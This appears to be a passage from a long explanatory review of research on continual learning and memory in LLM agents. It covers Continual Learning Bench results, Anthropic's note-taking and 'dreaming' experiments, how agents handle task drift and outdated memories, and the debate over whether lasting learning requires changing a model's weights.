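Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues released in June 2026, consists of six series with 301 problems in total. The problems in a series share a hidden structure, and an agent that works it out should do better on later problems. Stringing together problems from existing benchmarks would not achieve this. As Asawa explained in a talk in August, solving the first problem of a mathematics competition probably won't help someone much with the second.

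Two team members checked each series. Two or three specialists in the field then judged whether the work was realistic, whether knowledge from early problems would help with later ones, and whether the improvement would be large enough to measure.

| Series | Problems | What the agent can learn | Normalised gain of the best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates that hold across three stores | 71% |
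| Database questions | 40 | The meaning of obscure tables and columns | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Bug fixes in two codebases | 19 | Where the code is and how to test it | 23% |
| Survival estimates for a fictional disease | 20 | Which traits affect survival across five studies | 7% |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three types of opponent | 3% |

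Normalised gain is an agent's improvement over a copy of itself without memory, as a share of the largest possible improvement. The last column shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, calculated from the published totals for each series.

The average of the six figures is 25.4%, the highest of any system. Sales forecasting contributes almost half of that, although it accounts for only 12 of the 301 problems. In that series, the agent receives one store's sales for the past year, and older data disappear unless the agent has kept them. An agent with memory therefore has more data to forecast from. Keeping old data is closer to record-keeping than to discovering how an environment works. In poker, where the agent has to infer an opponent's strategy from how the opponent plays, even the best system gained very little.

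### A database that changes halfway

The database series shows most clearly what an agent has to learn and unlearn. The agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews without seeing a list of its tables. For each question, it can run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. If it uses q queries, its reward is

r = 1 − q/15

for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

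The eighth question is how many verified purchases there are in the electronics data. An agent without memory first has to find out that the table "g2_reviews" holds the electronics reviews and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases. If it needs three queries in all to answer, it earns 0.80. An agent that remembers both facts needs one query and earns 0.93.

Wrong answers reduce the reward much more. An agent that forgets electronics prices are in cents and reads 1999 as dollars may lose the whole reward. The three product groups also have different sets of tables. A column of outdated average ratings, which has values for only 30% of the office products, can also mislead the agent.

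After question 20, a migration changes the database in four ways:

- Electronics products get a second price column with updated prices, and the old column stays in place.
- Reviews of office products get a new column for verified purchases, but only 70% of its rows have values.
- The dates of musical instrument reviews move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original dates disappear.
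- The table of musical instrument attributes gets a new name and loses some rows, and a new table replaces it.

If the agent repeats an old query, only the renamed table is likely to produce an error message. A query on the old price column still runs but returns an outdated price, and a query on the old dates misses almost a third of the reviews. The new column for verified purchases can mislead an agent that abandons its old knowledge too readily. After the migration, "g2" still means electronics. According to the paper, the agent has to notice the migration itself, but Asawa said in the talk that the model is told about it.

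Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did best on this series, averaging a reward of 0.55 with experience and 0.21 without. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history averaged 0.38 with experience and 0.16 without. The copy without memory often scored zero on a question, so memory helped mainly by preventing failures. These averages combine the questions before and after the migration, so they don't show how much the migration lowered rewards. Asawa and colleagues report that agents commonly kept early, mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

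### Full history against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues compared several ways of carrying experience forward through a series of tasks. The simplest keeps the entire conversation in the context window. With a notepad, the model updates its own notes at each step and reads them at the next. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant. They also tested ACE (the playbook method) and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which compact their conversation as it grows. They ran each system five times on every series, except Codex, which they ran only once on most of them.

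| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of all six series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
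| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. When the model is held fixed, their results support a weaker claim. Full history clearly beat the notepad with Sonnet 4.6, and beat both the notepad and ACE with GPT-5.4. But it only tied with Mem0, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad was slightly ahead. The choice of model mattered at least as much, since the gain from full history ranged from 6.2% to 25.4% across models.

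ACE's results also varied between series. It had the highest reward of all twelve systems on bug fixes but gained almost nothing on radio monitoring. The overall ranking would mislead a user who works mainly on code.

In late November 2026, Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems and no Claude Fable model, but some of its figures differed from those in the paper. Full history and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, shared first place for gain at 24.1%. Mem0 gained 22.4%, more than full history with the same model (18.9%), and the notepad with GPT-5.4 gained 15.6%, double its figure in the paper. Because the figures changed, only the large differences between systems, such as ACE's gap to the leaders, are reliable.

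### How experience misled the agents

Some agents gave too much weight to the latest result. In one sales run, the agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. When its next score fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand, and forecast growth of about 16% a year, from 321 sales in 2036 to 580 in 2040. It reversed its forecast because of this one score, even though it had years of evidence about demand in New York.

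Other agents failed to use relevant experience at all. In the disease series, each study measures only some of the traits that define 36 groups of patients, so the agent has to estimate the rest from earlier studies. By the fifteenth study, one agent had already seen the relevant traits, but it decided that 28 of the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and submitted the same three survival rates for all of them. Its reward was 0.005, close to what it would have earned by ignoring the groups.

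In poker, five of the twelve systems earned less with experience than without it. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) over 120 hands without memory, but only 115 with its notepad. This may be because the opponents change four times, with two of the types returning later. A note that one opponent never folds would discourage the agent from bluffing against a later opponent who folds too often.

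To test whether knowledge survives such changes, Asawa and colleagues split each system's gain into two parts. The gain on the first problem after each change measures stability, and the gain on all other problems measures plasticity. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability, while full history and Claude Code adapted faster between changes. But the stability figures are based on very few problems. In the database series, only two of the 40 questions count towards stability, and one of them is the first, which the agent answers with no earlier experience.

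### Better notes from newer models

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) gives a more favourable picture of written memory. It covers knowledge that Claude gains from experience and saves for later sessions. As with compaction, the model has to select what to save before it is clear which information will be useful later.

One of Anthropic's experiments used the database series from Continual Learning Bench. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese news report on the article, Sonnet 4.6 recorded only untested guesses. Opus 5 was the first model to write files containing tested rules, earlier answers and warnings about traps. The newer Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained substantially from their memory.

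Asawa and colleagues' results for the same series fit this account. Sonnet 4.6 achieved 25% of the possible gain with its full history but only 11% with its notepad. A model that writes poor notes does better with its full history, so this advantage may shrink as models learn to write better notes.

Instructions can make up for some of the difference between models. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, reports that more explicit instructions raised an older model's score in one of Anthropic's experiments from 0.364 to 0.641. Older models sometimes needed to be told to read their notes, test their assumptions and save what they had verified, while stronger models often did better with broad goals. In 杨's account, a rigid rule to record only failures reduced the benefit of memory.

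Anthropic also had several models play *Pokémon Red*, a role-playing game in which the player collects eight badges. Sonnet 3.7 recorded battles, items and characters indiscriminately and produced 413 files in 10,000 steps. Many soon went out of date, and the model spent much of its effort searching through them. It won one badge. Fable 5 saved only strategies, plans and tested rules, in nine files by 杨's count and ten by Lorica's, and won four badges. Opus 5.5 finished the game.

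Fable 5 is far more capable than Sonnet 3.7, so it would probably have got further even with equally poor notes. To isolate the effect of memory, each model would also have to play with its notes erased. The database experiment is better evidence that note-taking has improved, because it shows what kinds of rules each model wrote down.

### Correcting notes between sessions

Even an agent that takes good notes writes some false ones. Anthropic addresses this with a process called dreaming, in which a model rereads the logs of past sessions while the agent is idle. The model corrects errors in the notes, fills gaps, links related notes, and selects a few important ones for the harness to load at the start of every session. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) connects this with "sleep-time compute", an earlier proposal by researchers at the company Letta and UC Berkeley.

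In one *Pokémon Red* run, Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building. Because of this note, it kept returning to the same part of the map and going in circles. During dreaming, the model compared the note with the original log and corrected the error, and Claude later got past that point.

The correction was possible because the original log still existed. But dreaming can't supply evidence that the agent never collected, such as the result of the pull that would have disproved the false rule on the lever machine.

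Checking a written rule against a long log is also laborious. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that kept its memory as prose and eventually condensed 2,416 entries into 106. The harness could not run these rules against the recorded game. A later version stored rules as programs, so the agent could replay the recorded game through a rule, and any mismatch showed that the rule needed revision.

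Dreaming takes extra computation, and notes that the harness loads into every session use up space in the context window and can make the model follow its instructions less reliably. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) points out that Anthropic's experiments differ in their models, data and scoring, so they don't provide a ranking of memory methods.

### Stored rules that never reach the agent

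An agent can write a correct rule and still not benefit from it. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested this with 25 types of grid puzzle from the first ARC benchmark. Each type appears eight times in a series of 200 puzzles, with the same rule and new grids each time, so the agent can reuse the rule but not an earlier answer.

For each puzzle, the agent can submit answers or request demonstrations. Each wrong answer or demonstration carries a penalty of 1, and failing the puzzle carries a penalty of 16. An agent that solves a puzzle after two demonstrations and one wrong answer gets a total penalty of 3. With perfect memory, it would get no penalty when that type of puzzle returned.

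After the series, Lenton and colleagues froze each agent's memory and gave it 100 new puzzles of the familiar types. They compared its spending with that of a stateless control. The table shows how much each form of memory saved:

| What the agent keeps | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Every demonstration it has bought, sorted by puzzle type | 37% | 44% |
| The demonstrations and a tested program for each type | 65% | 81% |
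| Its own notes in the harness prime-agent | −1% | 25% |
| Its own notes, with expert instructions | 3% | 74% |

Without expert instructions, the agents' own notes saved less than a simple store of old demonstrations. The 25% for GLM-5.3 Flash is an average over three runs. The paper's main table gives only 12%, which could be due to chance.

GLM-5.3 Flash had written down a rule for every type of puzzle. But prime-agent showed it only six entries from memory, and selected them before it had information about which puzzle was next. Those entries included the right rule on only 40 of 154 returns (26%). The stored notes alone would have suggested that the agent had learned every rule, although it could seldom use them.

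Two other harnesses, hermes-agent and openclaw, failed for different reasons when Lenton and colleagues ran them with GPT-6 Luna. The notes in hermes-agent reached the model every time but contained only general advice. In openclaw, nothing moved into long-term memory.

Showing the model more entries might not solve the problem. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found that a rule could improve performance when the harness retrieved it only for the matching type of task, but lower performance when it retrieved the rule for every task.

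Expert instructions had a much larger effect. They told the agent to write a program for each type of puzzle, test it on the demonstrations, save it and reuse it. With these instructions, GPT-6 Luna saved 62% to 72% in the three harnesses. The harnesses could evidently store useful knowledge, but the models did not store it without being told to. Qwen3.5-9B needed more help. It saved 34% when GLM-5.3 Flash wrote the notes and both models had the instructions.

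These results may understate what prime-agent can do, because some of its built-in skills, including one for refining its memory, failed to load in the experiment. The expert instructions also contained a good strategy for this kind of puzzle, and someone who deploys an agent in an unfamiliar field may not know an equivalent strategy.

### Familiar tasks and new ones

Reusing a rule when the same type of puzzle returns is easier than becoming better at puzzles in general. Lenton and colleagues therefore also gave the agents 100 puzzles of types they had never seen. These puzzles were built from the same set of 160 basic operations as those in the series, so an agent could in principle have noted the operations and combined them in new ways.

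None of the agents with notes or stored programs saved a measurable amount on the unseen types. The program library saved 81% on familiar types with GLM-5.3 Flash but only 5% on unseen ones, and that 5% could be due to chance.

Only further training helped. Qwen3.5-9B, trained during the series to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash, saved 57% on familiar types and 29% on unseen ones. It solved 47 to 52 of the 100 unseen puzzles, compared with 18 before training. Some of that increase came from learning to use the harness, since the untrained model solved 31 with a simpler set-up. But the trained model clearly did better than that, so it had also become better at the puzzles.

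The training relied on a stronger teacher model that had the expert instructions. But notes from the same teacher did not help Qwen3.5-9B with unseen types, so notes were a poor way to pass on a general skill, at least for a small model.

### Why the results differ

Differences in model strength explain part of the disagreement. With the same expert instructions, GLM-5.3 Flash saved 74% on familiar puzzles, while Qwen3.5-9B saved 3%. Anthropic's newest models write rules they have tested, but most of the models Asawa and colleagues compared are older. Opus 4.7 gained less from its full history than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 did, though, so general ability doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

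The length of the series determines whether an agent can keep its full history. Answering all 40 database questions with Sonnet 4.6 and its full history cost only $1.90, which suggests that the history was fairly short. In *Pokémon Red*, if each step added just 500 tokens, 10,000 steps would produce five million tokens, five times what a million-token context window can hold. Keeping the full history may be best for a few dozen problems, but an agent that plays for thousands of steps has to select what to keep.

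The studies also differed in what they compared memory with. Asawa and colleagues compared written notes with the full history, and the notes usually did worse. *Continual-ARC* started a new conversation for every puzzle, so it did not test full history. Its closest equivalent was the store of old demonstrations, which also worked better than the agents' own notes unless an expert had told the agent what to write.

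Similarly, in *Evo-Memory*, by Wei and colleagues, simply retrieving whole past attempts at similar tasks did better than several more elaborate memory systems. Memory helped more when the tasks in a series resembled one another. Keeping the original evidence seems to be a good default as long as the harness can find the relevant part, and rules become more useful once the agent has tested them.

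Nobody knows whether this holds over much longer series. Asawa said that the team kept the series moderately long to limit the cost of testing, whereas people keep learning over hundreds or thousands of problems. He left open whether using the full history would work less well at that length, and whether methods that change the model's weights would do better.

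## What happens when the tasks or the rules change?

In Asawa and colleagues' database series, the tables changed halfway through, and some of what the agents had learned became false. Researchers use the term "drift" for a change in the tasks or rules while an agent is working. Drift takes several forms, and the right response to one form can do harm in another.

### Three kinds of change

Sometimes the details change but the rules stay the same. For example, the lever machine starts each episode with a different paying lever, and some Learn2Play Bench games reshuffle their guests or menus. The agent should transfer what it learned by applying the old rules to the new details. Agents could do this to some extent as early as 2023. *CLIN* reports that an agent with fixed weights kept a memory of its simulated science experiments, which raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments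 and by 13 points on new tasks.

New tasks can also require different rules. Suppose the agent has to play a second lever machine, on which the paying lever moves left after each win. The rule for the first machine is still true, and the agent will need it again, so it should keep the two rules separate and use each on the right machine.

Finally, an old fact can become false. If a mechanic rebuilds the first machine so that its paying lever moves left from now on, the agent has to unlearn the old rule, or at least stop acting on it.

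A second machine and a rebuilt machine look the same at first. In either case, the agent wins on lever 2, pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. It can't tell from the missing coin whether to add a second rule or discard the first, so it needs other evidence, such as a label on the machine. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) tests how memory systems decide whether new evidence should replace an old memory, leave it alone or coexist with it.

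### One harness for a changing series

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) point out in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* that most published gains come from optimising an agent once for a fixed benchmark. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the type of task keeps changing. Their agents used Gemini 3.6 Flash with fixed weights, and each agent kept a single harness for a whole series of tasks. After each training task, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. It was not told the type of task or when the type changed.

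The tasks came from the science simulation ScienceWorld and two other benchmarks. BIRD asks questions about databases, and BFCL contains user requests that the agent fulfils by calling software functions. Each series consisted of blocks of 50 tasks of one type:

| Series | Blocks, in order | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Three BIRD databases | The tables and their conventions |
| Workflow | BFCL requests with missing details, then complete requests | Whether the agent should ask the user questions |
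| Domain | ScienceWorld, complete BFCL requests, one BIRD database | The whole environment |
| Compound | Two BIRD databases, incomplete BFCL requests, complete BFCL requests | Topic, then domain, then workflow |

Chen and colleagues compared three methods: ReasoningBank, which retrieved one stored lesson for each task; GEPA, which rewrites the prompt; and Meta-Harness, which rewrites the harness. After each block, they froze the harness and tested it on separate tasks of every type in the series, with eight attempts per task.

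### Measuring learning and damage

Plasticity is how much an agent learns from the current tasks, and stability is how well it avoids damage to its performance on other tasks. Let A(t, k) be the agent's accuracy on task type k after t training tasks, and Bₖ its accuracy with the original harness. The block for type k ends after task τₖ, and the series ends after task T. Plasticity is the improvement by the end of a type's own block:

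Pₖ = A(τₖ, k) − Bₖ

Damage can occur before or after that block. Interference is the average drop below the original accuracy in tests before the block begins:

Iₖ = average of max(0, Bₖ − A(t, k))

Forgetting is the drop from the end of the block to the end of the series:

Fₖ = max(0, A(τₖ, k) − A(T, k))

Stability is S = −(I + F), where I is interference and F is forgetting, each averaged over all the task types, so a perfectly stable agent scores zero. Interference for the first type in a series and forgetting for the last count as zero, because neither can occur.

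The workflow series includes incomplete requests. For example, a user might ask for a flight without giving a date, and the agent should ask for the date. With the original harness, the agent usually guessed, and its accuracy was 53.8%. After 50 training tasks with GEPA, it asked for clarification in 29.8% of test attempts, and its accuracy rose to 69.3%.

The next block contained only complete requests and penalised needless questions. GEPA rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would call the functions directly. The agent then asked for clarification in only 11.2% of attempts at incomplete requests. Its accuracy on these requests fell by 13.0 points (forgetting) after an earlier gain of 15.5 points (plasticity), which left it 2.5 points above its starting accuracy. Its accuracy on complete requests rose by 6.5 points.

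This is an unusually bad case. In the compound series, which ends with the same two types of request, GEPA gained 14.0 points on incomplete requests and later lost only 2.0.

### Results over all four series

The averages, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Gain at the end | Average gain during the series | Plasticity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 3.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | −4.3 |
| ReasoningBank | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 | −1.9 |
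| Meta-Harness | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −2.1 |

On average, all three methods ended with better results than the original harness, so the gains from learning outweighed the damage. The exception was the topic series, where final results ranged from −1.7 to +0.3.

Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods gain plasticity by giving up stability. The comparison between GEPA and ReasoningBank fits this conclusion, but Meta-Harness was both less plastic and slightly less stable than ReasoningBank. Part of the trade-off follows from the definitions, because an agent that has learned more has more to forget. GEPA forgot the most but still finished with the largest gain.

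The smaller differences may be noise. Most accuracy scores are based on 400 attempts, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to 3.5 points from chance alone. The interference and forgetting measures count drops in accuracy but ignore rises, so noise also makes every method look somewhat unstable. GEPA's loss of 13.0 points is too large for noise to explain.

### Edits that affect every task

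GEPA and Meta-Harness put what they learn into a prompt or program that the agent uses for every task. After the two database blocks in the compound series, GEPA's prompt required the agent to inspect the available data and test its commands before answering. On incomplete requests, this encouraged the agent to look things up when it should have asked the user. GEPA's accuracy on these requests fell 6.8 points below the original before it had trained on any of them.

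Later edits can also remove earlier lessons. In the topic series, the share of GEPA's strategy text devoted to rules about the first database, on Formula 1 racing, fell from 100% to 40%. Accuracy on that database fell from 7.5 points above the original to 2.0 points below it. In the compound series, GEPA condensed seven sections of database rules into one, from 3,386 characters to 1,034, and a 4.0-point gain on the racing database disappeared.

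However, most of a skill can remain after its rules are shortened. The other database in the compound series kept 6.0 of its 7.0 points, although its share of the text had fallen to 15%. In the domain series, GEPA added a new section for each environment, kept its six sections on science experiments word for word, and showed no forgetting, but the method does not guarantee this.

A faulty edit to the harness's code can also lower an agent's score, without any loss of knowledge. *SEAGym* (2026) describes a faulty change to how an agent's harness assembled messages. It caused errors across many tasks, including some that the agent solved both before the change and after it was repaired. A drop in the score alone would not show whether the cause was a bug or a loss of knowledge.

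One safeguard is to test each edit before accepting it. Meta-Harness tests edits on tasks of the current type, and it rejected at least half of the proposed edits in the topic and workflow series. When Chen and colleagues removed the check, stability fell from −0.3 to −3.1 in the topic series and from −0.5 to −5.5 in the workflow series. But the check slowed learning, and it did not protect performance on other types of task. During the block of complete requests in the compound series, Meta-Harness accepted an edit that lowered accuracy on incomplete requests by 10.2 points.

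### Retrieval that confuses similar tasks

ReasoningBank, which makes no such shared edits, worked well in the domain series, where the types of task look very different. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical embeddings, a new task typically scored 0.80 to 0.95 against the closest stored task of the same type, and 0.57 to 0.63 against the closest of another type. Once the agent had lessons for a type of task, it never retrieved a lesson from another domain, and it forgot nothing.

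For both complete and incomplete requests, the closest match had a similarity score of about 0.84 whether it came from the same type of request or the other type, so no similarity threshold could separate them. By the end of the workflow series, the agent retrieved a lesson from complete requests in 52% of its attempts at incomplete ones, and accuracy had fallen by 8.0 points. This retrieval error was equally common in the compound series but lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points there, perhaps because the agent had gained only 5.0 points to begin with.

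ReasoningBank also retrieves the closest lesson even when none is relevant. In the topic series, lessons from the first two databases lowered accuracy on the third by 3.5 points. Requiring a minimum similarity might prevent some of these errors, but the threshold would be hard to set because questions about different databases had similarity scores of 0.60 to 0.64, barely higher than tasks from different environments.

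Retraining a network can overwrite old skills in its weights. A memory store can keep every old lesson, but the prompt has limited space for them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, says that external memory moves the conflict between stability (keeping what was learned) and plasticity (learning new things) but does not remove it.

Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, examined this competition with Qwen-Plus. In a simulated household, the agent first practised putting objects somewhere, then practised putting clean objects somewhere. In a grid world, it first practised reaching or handling objects and opening doors, then finding objects. Each phase had 200 training tasks. Hu and colleagues stored either raw trajectories or short written insights, and measured success on the second type of task with and without memories of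 the first:

| What the memory contains | Household, second task only | Household, both tasks | Grid world, second task only | Grid world, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trajectories | 80.5% | 71.0% | 53.5% | 46.0% |
| Written insights | 65.5% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 55.0% |

Trajectories from the first task lowered success on the second, while insights raised it. An old household trajectory shows the agent picking up an object and putting it down, without the cleaning step. Success fell most, by 26.1 points, on the household tasks that the agent failed without any memory.

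Hu and colleagues conclude that abstract insights are safer to reuse across tasks. The table also supports keeping experience from different tasks separate, since the best household result came from trajectories of the second task alone. An agent that could tell the two tasks apart would do better to ignore the first task's trajectories than to summarise both sets.

How the harness divides its notes also matters. In the grid world, storing each insight as a separate entry gave the largest transfer, 15.0 points, but success on the first task later fell by 10.0 points. The old insights were still in the store, but many nearly identical new ones crowded them out of the search results. The transfer raised success from 32.0% to only 47.0%, still below the 55.0% with bundled insights. Hu and colleagues ran each condition only twice, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

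### Tasks in blocks or mixed together

Mixing task types in a series might keep an agent from forgetting, because the agent keeps seeing every type. Chen and colleagues tested this by shuffling the four types in the compound series. GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because the types still competed for space in the prompt. ReasoningBank's gain fell from 2.8 to 2.3, and only Meta-Harness's rose, from 0.8 to 1.9.

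Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStream*, made a broader comparison, with five methods, three models and six benchmarks that included coding, web research and customer service. The agents either kept a separate memory for each benchmark, worked through the benchmarks in order with one memory, or faced all the tasks shuffled together. They had no correct answers to learn from and had to judge their own attempts. The table shows the average gain over the same models without memory, in percentage points:

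| Method | Separate memories | One after another | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 2.28 | 2.26 | −1.26 |
| Harness rewriting | 1.91 | −0.86 | 1.01 |
| A-Mem | 1.93 | 1.71 | 2.22 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.78 | 0.46 | 1.79 |
| AutoSkill | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

ACE and harness rewriting put experience into the prompt, and both did best with separate memories. The other three methods retrieve only entries that seem relevant, and they did best with shuffled tasks. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that a shared prompt works less well when tasks are mixed. But much of the evidence comes from one benchmark, customer service. With Claude Opus 4.7, ACE scored 93.3% on it with a separate memory and 72.0% with shuffled tasks, and this 21.3-point drop accounts for about 70% of ACE's overall drop.

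The benefit of experience also depended on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.4 points on average and Opus 4.7 gained 1.2, while GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with experience than without. Yan and colleagues suggest that a weak model collects too few successes to learn from. But GPT-5.4 was weak only in their set-up. Its score of 2% on a test of expert knowledge, compared with 52% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, suggests a problem with the set-up more than a lack of ability.

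Such small gains might also mean that the tasks had little in common. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built series in which later tasks can reuse specific parts of earlier ones, such as a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a workflow, and compared them with ordinary series that do not guarantee anything reusable. How much agents learned differed clearly between memory designs on the controlled series, but little on the ordinary ones. Gains were often small on ordinary series and on held-out tasks, and memory sometimes made performance worse. A benchmark therefore needs controlled series to measure whether an agent can transfer what it knows, and ordinary series to measure whether irrelevant memories harm it.

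### When old facts become false

Separate memories do not help if the stored information is no longer true. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, studied this with a series of 160 tasks in which the correct tool depended on a hidden rule. The rule stayed stable at first, then changed slightly, then reversed completely, and finally returned to its original form. During the reversal, the success rates were:

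| Memory | Success |
|---|---|
| Keeps everything (append-only) | 0.210 |
| Keeps the latest successful tool | 0.210 |
| None | 0.309 |
| Clears everything after failures | 0.796 |
| Withdraws contradicted entries (TEPA) | 0.950 |

An agent with an append-only memory did worse than one with no memory, because it kept using tools that no longer worked. Keeping only the latest success did not help, because the outdated entry stays until a different tool succeeds, and an agent that relies on the entry seldom tries another. The agent with the false note about the lever machine was stuck in the same way.

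TEPA gives each memory a key, which identifies what it is about, and a value, such as the tool that worked. It counts the confirmations s and contradictions f of each value and estimates the chance that the value is still correct:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The harness withdraws an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This test alone would be slow, because an entry with 20 confirmations would need 49 contradictions before it was withdrawn. TEPA therefore also withdraws an entry if its recent success rate drops below 0.34 over at least three outcomes, so two contradictions in the last three outcomes are enough. TEPA's own success rate of 0.950 corresponds to about two failures in the 40 tasks of the reversal. Withdrawn entries go into an archive, and the harness can restore them if the old rule returns.

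These results show how outdated memories can do harm, but not how often a language model would follow them. Zhou and colleagues used fixed programs to choose the tools, whereas a language model might notice the contradiction and try something else. They repeated the test with real files and got nearly the same figures, but again without a language model.

In another test, a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, answered questions about a list of facts in which later entries replaced earlier ones. It answered 58.3% correctly when the memory kept everything and 89.0% with TEPA. Overwriting each old fact with the new one also gave 89.0%, so TEPA's counts and archive did not improve accuracy when the new facts were stated outright.

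### Replacing old facts without losing good ones

Several other studies support removing outdated facts before the model sees them. According to *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents that retrieve an old and a new value together sometimes pick the old one or average the two. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that a fixed rule for replacing outdated facts reduced the errors they caused to almost zero. *MoM* (2026) tested a system that resolves conflicts only when it receives a question. The system's accuracy on simple questions fell from 69% with a short history to 39% with one about 40 times as long, and it gave more outdated answers than systems that resolve conflicts when they store a fact.

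A model asked to replace outdated facts can delete too much. *StaleBench* (2026) describes a method in which a model decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each of the five stored facts closest to a new statement. Only 1.3% of the final answers were out of date, but the model also deleted facts about unrelated people or things. For 13.3% of the facts, the search results no longer contained any version of the fact.

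Overwriting can also destroy the record of what went wrong. *AMBER* (2026) tracked web agents that had tried an invalid action and received an error message. When agents rewrote their memory at each step, only 25.6% of trajectories still contained the message by the second step, and 0.8% by the fifth. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to their memory. A record that a command fails stays useful until the command changes, unlike an old address after someone has moved.

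TEPA handles this by withdrawing only entries that share a key with the new evidence, but this depends on the keys being correct. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, success during the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777. TEPA also did badly on questions that require combining several facts, answering 4% correctly, compared with 8% for a memory that kept everything. On the longest history, TEPA got none right, while the other memory got 35%.

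A stored fact can become outdated even when no new message mentions it. If a user mentions moving to another city, for example, the agent should stop recommending their old gym. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios where they had to infer conflicts between old and new information, and found that they had particular difficulty when a change to one fact made another outdated, as in this example. Models sometimes recognised that a memory was outdated but still did not act on the new information, especially when a question assumed that the old information was true. Checking for such conflicts when storing new information improved the results substantially.

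## Does lasting learning require changing the weights?

The agents in the previous section kept what they learned in prompts, programs and notes, while the language model's weights stayed fixed. Some researchers doubt that this can amount to lasting learning and think an agent's weights have to change as it works.

### The two positions

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they defend the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep updating the approximation. Sutton objects to the term "continual learning" because he considers all learning continual. He thinks language models represent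 roughly a quarter of intelligence.

Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view after spending perhaps more than a hundred hours using the models to build small tools to help produce his show, the Dwarkesh Podcast. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he concluded that it is hard to get humanlike labour out of language models because they don't build up skill on the job as a person does. In a follow-up, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he pointed out that AI companies were trying to train many specific skills into their models in advance. He argued that this would make little sense if the models were close to learning as people do.

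Other researchers leave the model unchanged and improve the harness around it. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a system in which one component proposes changes to the harness after the agent has acted. A second component accepts a change only if it is valid, improves current performance, and preserves behaviour that used to work. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, is less pessimistic than Patel about many of the obstacles he describes.

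The big world hypothesis implies that something in the agent must keep changing, but the weights need not be what changes. A network with fixed weights can carry out a learning procedure on the text in its context window, and the harness can keep changing that text. Patel's point about training in advance does not settle the question either, because methods such as ORBIT use training to make a model better at learning in context.

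The stronger argument for changing the weights is that text may not be able to hold everything an agent needs to learn. A model can use only as many notes at once as fit in its context window, and it has to interpret them afresh each time with whatever skill its weights give it. Someone who has read an excellent driving manual knows the rules but can't yet drive well. If much of what an agent has to learn is a skill like driving, better notes will help only up to a point.

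### How new training erases old skills

Changing the weights has its own serious drawback, the loss of old skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A network does not keep each skill in a separate place, so training on a new task also changes weights that older tasks depend on.

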